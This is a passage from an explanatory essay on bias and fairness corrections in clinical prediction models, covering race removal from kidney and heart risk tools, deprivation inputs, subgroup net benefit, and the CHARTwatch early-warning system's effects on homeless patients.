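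Some combinations did work. A random forest trained on reweighted data with balanced samples from each group had a gap of 1.4 points, down from 6.3, and lost only 0.01 in AUROC. But when someone tries many combinations and keeps the best, some of its apparent advantage will be due to chance, so it needs to be tested on new patients.

The size of the effects is doubtful too. The paper gives the uncorrected decision tree a gap of 100 points, which would mean, for instance, that it caught every stroke in one group and none in another. That is hard to believe because the smaller groups should have had about 50 strokes each. For another model, the uncorrected gap is 17.4 points in one table, but the changes in a second table imply 50. Souligne and colleagues conclude that developers have to test fixes systematically on their own data, which seems right whatever the exact figures are. A hospital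 that buys a model "with bias mitigation" can't assume that the mitigation helped.

### Removing race from a model

Developers can also change the inputs. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. However, 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity in some way as of March 2025, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025).

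The best-documented case is a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. It does not predict an outcome, but doctors compare its result with a threshold, as they do with a prediction model. The old version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). In the United States, patients can start to collect waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 without this increase would have had an official estimate of about 21, and could not have started collecting waiting time.

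American laboratories phased out the old formula, and from 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost under it. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had gained time, a median of 1.7 years, according to an epocrates summary of a study in JAMA Internal Medicine. The policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

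An analysis reported by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received the correction in the first year or so. Most of those patients were older, and most were women. This is a rare case in which a correction for race mainly reached older people, but it could help only those already on the list. It did nothing for patients who had never been referred, and poor patients are probably over-represented among them. Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients* reports that transplant centres have applied the policy unevenly.

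The kidney formula was biased in a known direction, so removing race helped the people it had harmed. In other models, race raises the predicted risk of a group that really is at higher risk, and removing it can do harm. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, built models to predict type 2 diabetes within five years in 477,558 British volunteers aged 40 to 70. The model without ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian and Black people, so fewer of them would have been offered a place on a prevention programme.

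UTICalc's developers replaced race with two clinical inputs in their calculator for urinary infections. Anderson and colleagues found that, after this change, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter test and 7 lost one. Among the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. As described earlier, the children's expected outcomes barely changed.

### Adding deprivation, or building separate models

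The American Heart Association has removed race from its calculator of heart disease risk, WHYY reports. The older calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, according to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*. The new PREVENT equations leave out race and let doctors add a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. This should raise the scores of people in poor neighbourhoods whatever their race. But the index does not help a Black patient in a prosperous neighbourhood whose risk is higher for other reasons. The equations also cover only people aged 30 to 79, which excludes anyone 80 or older.

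Deprivation data often add little to a model that already has detailed clinical data. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants* (2023) linked intensive care records to social data on patients' ZIP codes and found no improvement in predicting death or readmission for patients in general. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that adding a deprivation score to their lung cancer model made no meaningful difference. These results fit with the studies described earlier, in which social data improved predictions for one racial group only, because an average across all patients can hide such a benefit.

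Adding deprivation as a single input also cannot correct an error specific to a combination of attributes. In the earlier example of eight groups with true risks of 20% or 40%, a model that predicts 30% for everyone is already calibrated by age, by race and by income. If the developer adds all three as separate inputs to a regression, each coefficient will be zero and the predictions will not change. The model needs a term for the three attributes together, and the developer needs enough patients to estimate it. Machine learning models can learn such patterns without an explicit term, but they also need enough patients in each group.

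A separate model for each group would allow the effect of every input to differ between groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built separate models for each ethnicity, letting each one borrow data from similar patients in other groups. These performed about as well as one model that included ethnicity as an input. In a study of 477,558 people, the figures imply only about 330 cases of diabetes among Black participants, so splitting them into five levels of deprivation would leave about 65 cases for each model. Each model would then have to borrow most of its data from other groups, so it would hardly be separate.

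### The objection that fairness levels down

Many corrections are designed to equalize error rates across groups, but a model can achieve this by getting worse for the group it serves best, without improving for any other. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite research that found this happening in practice, and they consider strict equality the wrong aim in health care. The training method in the Boston study avoids the problem because it targets the false negative rate of the worst-served group.

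Their proposal is to judge a correction by what it does for the health of each group. They start from net benefit, a standard measure that counts the patients whom a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. To compare groups, they add the group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ/N) × (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP)

Here π (pi) is the share of the group who will have the outcome, N is the number of people in the group, and t is the threshold. TP is the number of people flagged correctly, and FP is the number flagged wrongly. λ (lambda) measures how well the treatment works, from 0 if it has no effect to 1 if it always prevents the outcome. A group scores 1 if nobody gets the disease and 0 if everybody gets it and nobody is treated.

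For the diabetes model, the threshold is 15% and λ is 0.58, the reduction in risk from a real prevention programme. Suppose 60 people in a group of 1,000 would develop diabetes and the model flags 100 people, 25 of them correctly. Each false alarm offsets 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 of a correct flag. The starting value is 0.94, the share of the group who would not develop diabetes. The model adds 0.58 × (25 − 0.176 × 75) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0068, equivalent to preventing diabetes in 68 of every 10,000 people.

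The real results, per 10,000 people, were as follows for the model that included ethnicity.

| | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other ethnicity | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 (interval 32 to 66). Without ethnicity, the model's benefit to Asian people was 32 lower, so more than half of their gain came from that input. The researchers also calculated that sending a random 5% of people on the programme would narrow the gap, but by harming both groups through false alarms. Judged by the gap alone, this would have counted as an improvement.

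If there is no limit on treatment, a hospital can use whichever model is best for each group without making any group worse off. When treatment is limited, the groups' interests conflict. In the lung cancer example, the researchers supposed that only 3% of people could have a scan and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. The thresholds that most favoured the deprived fifth raised that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the average benefit for the whole population by 0.8 per 10,000. If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else lost about 2 per 10,000. Many people would accept that trade-off, though it means some patients lose scans so that others can have them.

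Subgroup net benefit is a better test of a correction than equal error rates, but it is awkward to apply to old age. Older people have higher rates of most diseases, so they nearly always start from the lowest position, and a rule that favours the group with the lowest figure would favour them however well the model already served them. Comparing groups' gains seems more useful than comparing their totals. Palliative care is also difficult because it does not aim to prevent death, so λ would have to represent something harder to measure, such as pain relief. Anderson and colleagues object that net benefit adds up gains and losses, and so cannot represent a patient who is especially averse to risk.

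Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also does not account for outcomes or inputs that doctors measure less accurately in some groups, and that they had too few people to examine combinations of attributes. They suggest concentrating on a few groups with a known history of worse health, possibly defined by several attributes.

### What happens after the flag

Even a perfectly corrected score only helps if someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital reduces its model's FNR to 30% for both poorer and better-off patients, but doctors arrange a consultation for 80% of the better-off patients flagged and 50% of the poorer ones. Palliative care then reaches 56% of better-off patients who die and 35% of poorer ones, and an audit of the model would not detect that gap.

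CHARTwatch, an early-warning model at a Toronto hospital, shows how much can depend on the response to a model's predictions. It predicts death or transfer to intensive care among patients on general medical wards. After an alert, staff follow a standard procedure to reassess the patient and review the care plan. In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared groups before and after the hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The model identified a similar share of deteriorating patients in every group but raised more false alarms among the oldest.

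The largest change was among homeless patients. Before the model went live, 2.7% of them received a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation and other life-prolonging treatment. Afterwards, 27.5% did. The rate did not change significantly for other patients. One explanation is that staff had rarely discussed these wishes with homeless patients until a procedure required it for every patient with an alert. Better accuracy cannot have been the cause, because there was no earlier version of the model.

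Evidence from an American hospital makes that explanation plausible. Early in the pandemic, homeless patients there had about 80% lower odds of having an order that limited treatment, according to *Evaluating disparities in code status designation among patients admitted with COVID-19*. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other characteristics (odds ratio 0.6, interval 0.1 to 3.3), so those characteristics may partly explain it.

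The rise may not be an improvement, because an order can record either a wish for full treatment or a decision to forgo it, and the percentages do not separate the two. The same figures could result from careful talks with each patient, which would have given homeless people something that others already had, or from staff hurrying people with no relatives present into refusing resuscitation, which would have done harm.

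The before-and-after comparison of homeless patients also ran through the pandemic. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, such studies cannot separate a model's effect from changes that were already under way. The main CHARTwatch study followed 8,470 admissions to wards without alerts as well, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, but the comparison of homeless patients included only wards with alerts.

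Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but did not change significantly within any single group. Colacci and colleagues had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts, and they used neighbourhood measures in place of patients' own race and income. There were too few deaths and transfers to examine combined groups.
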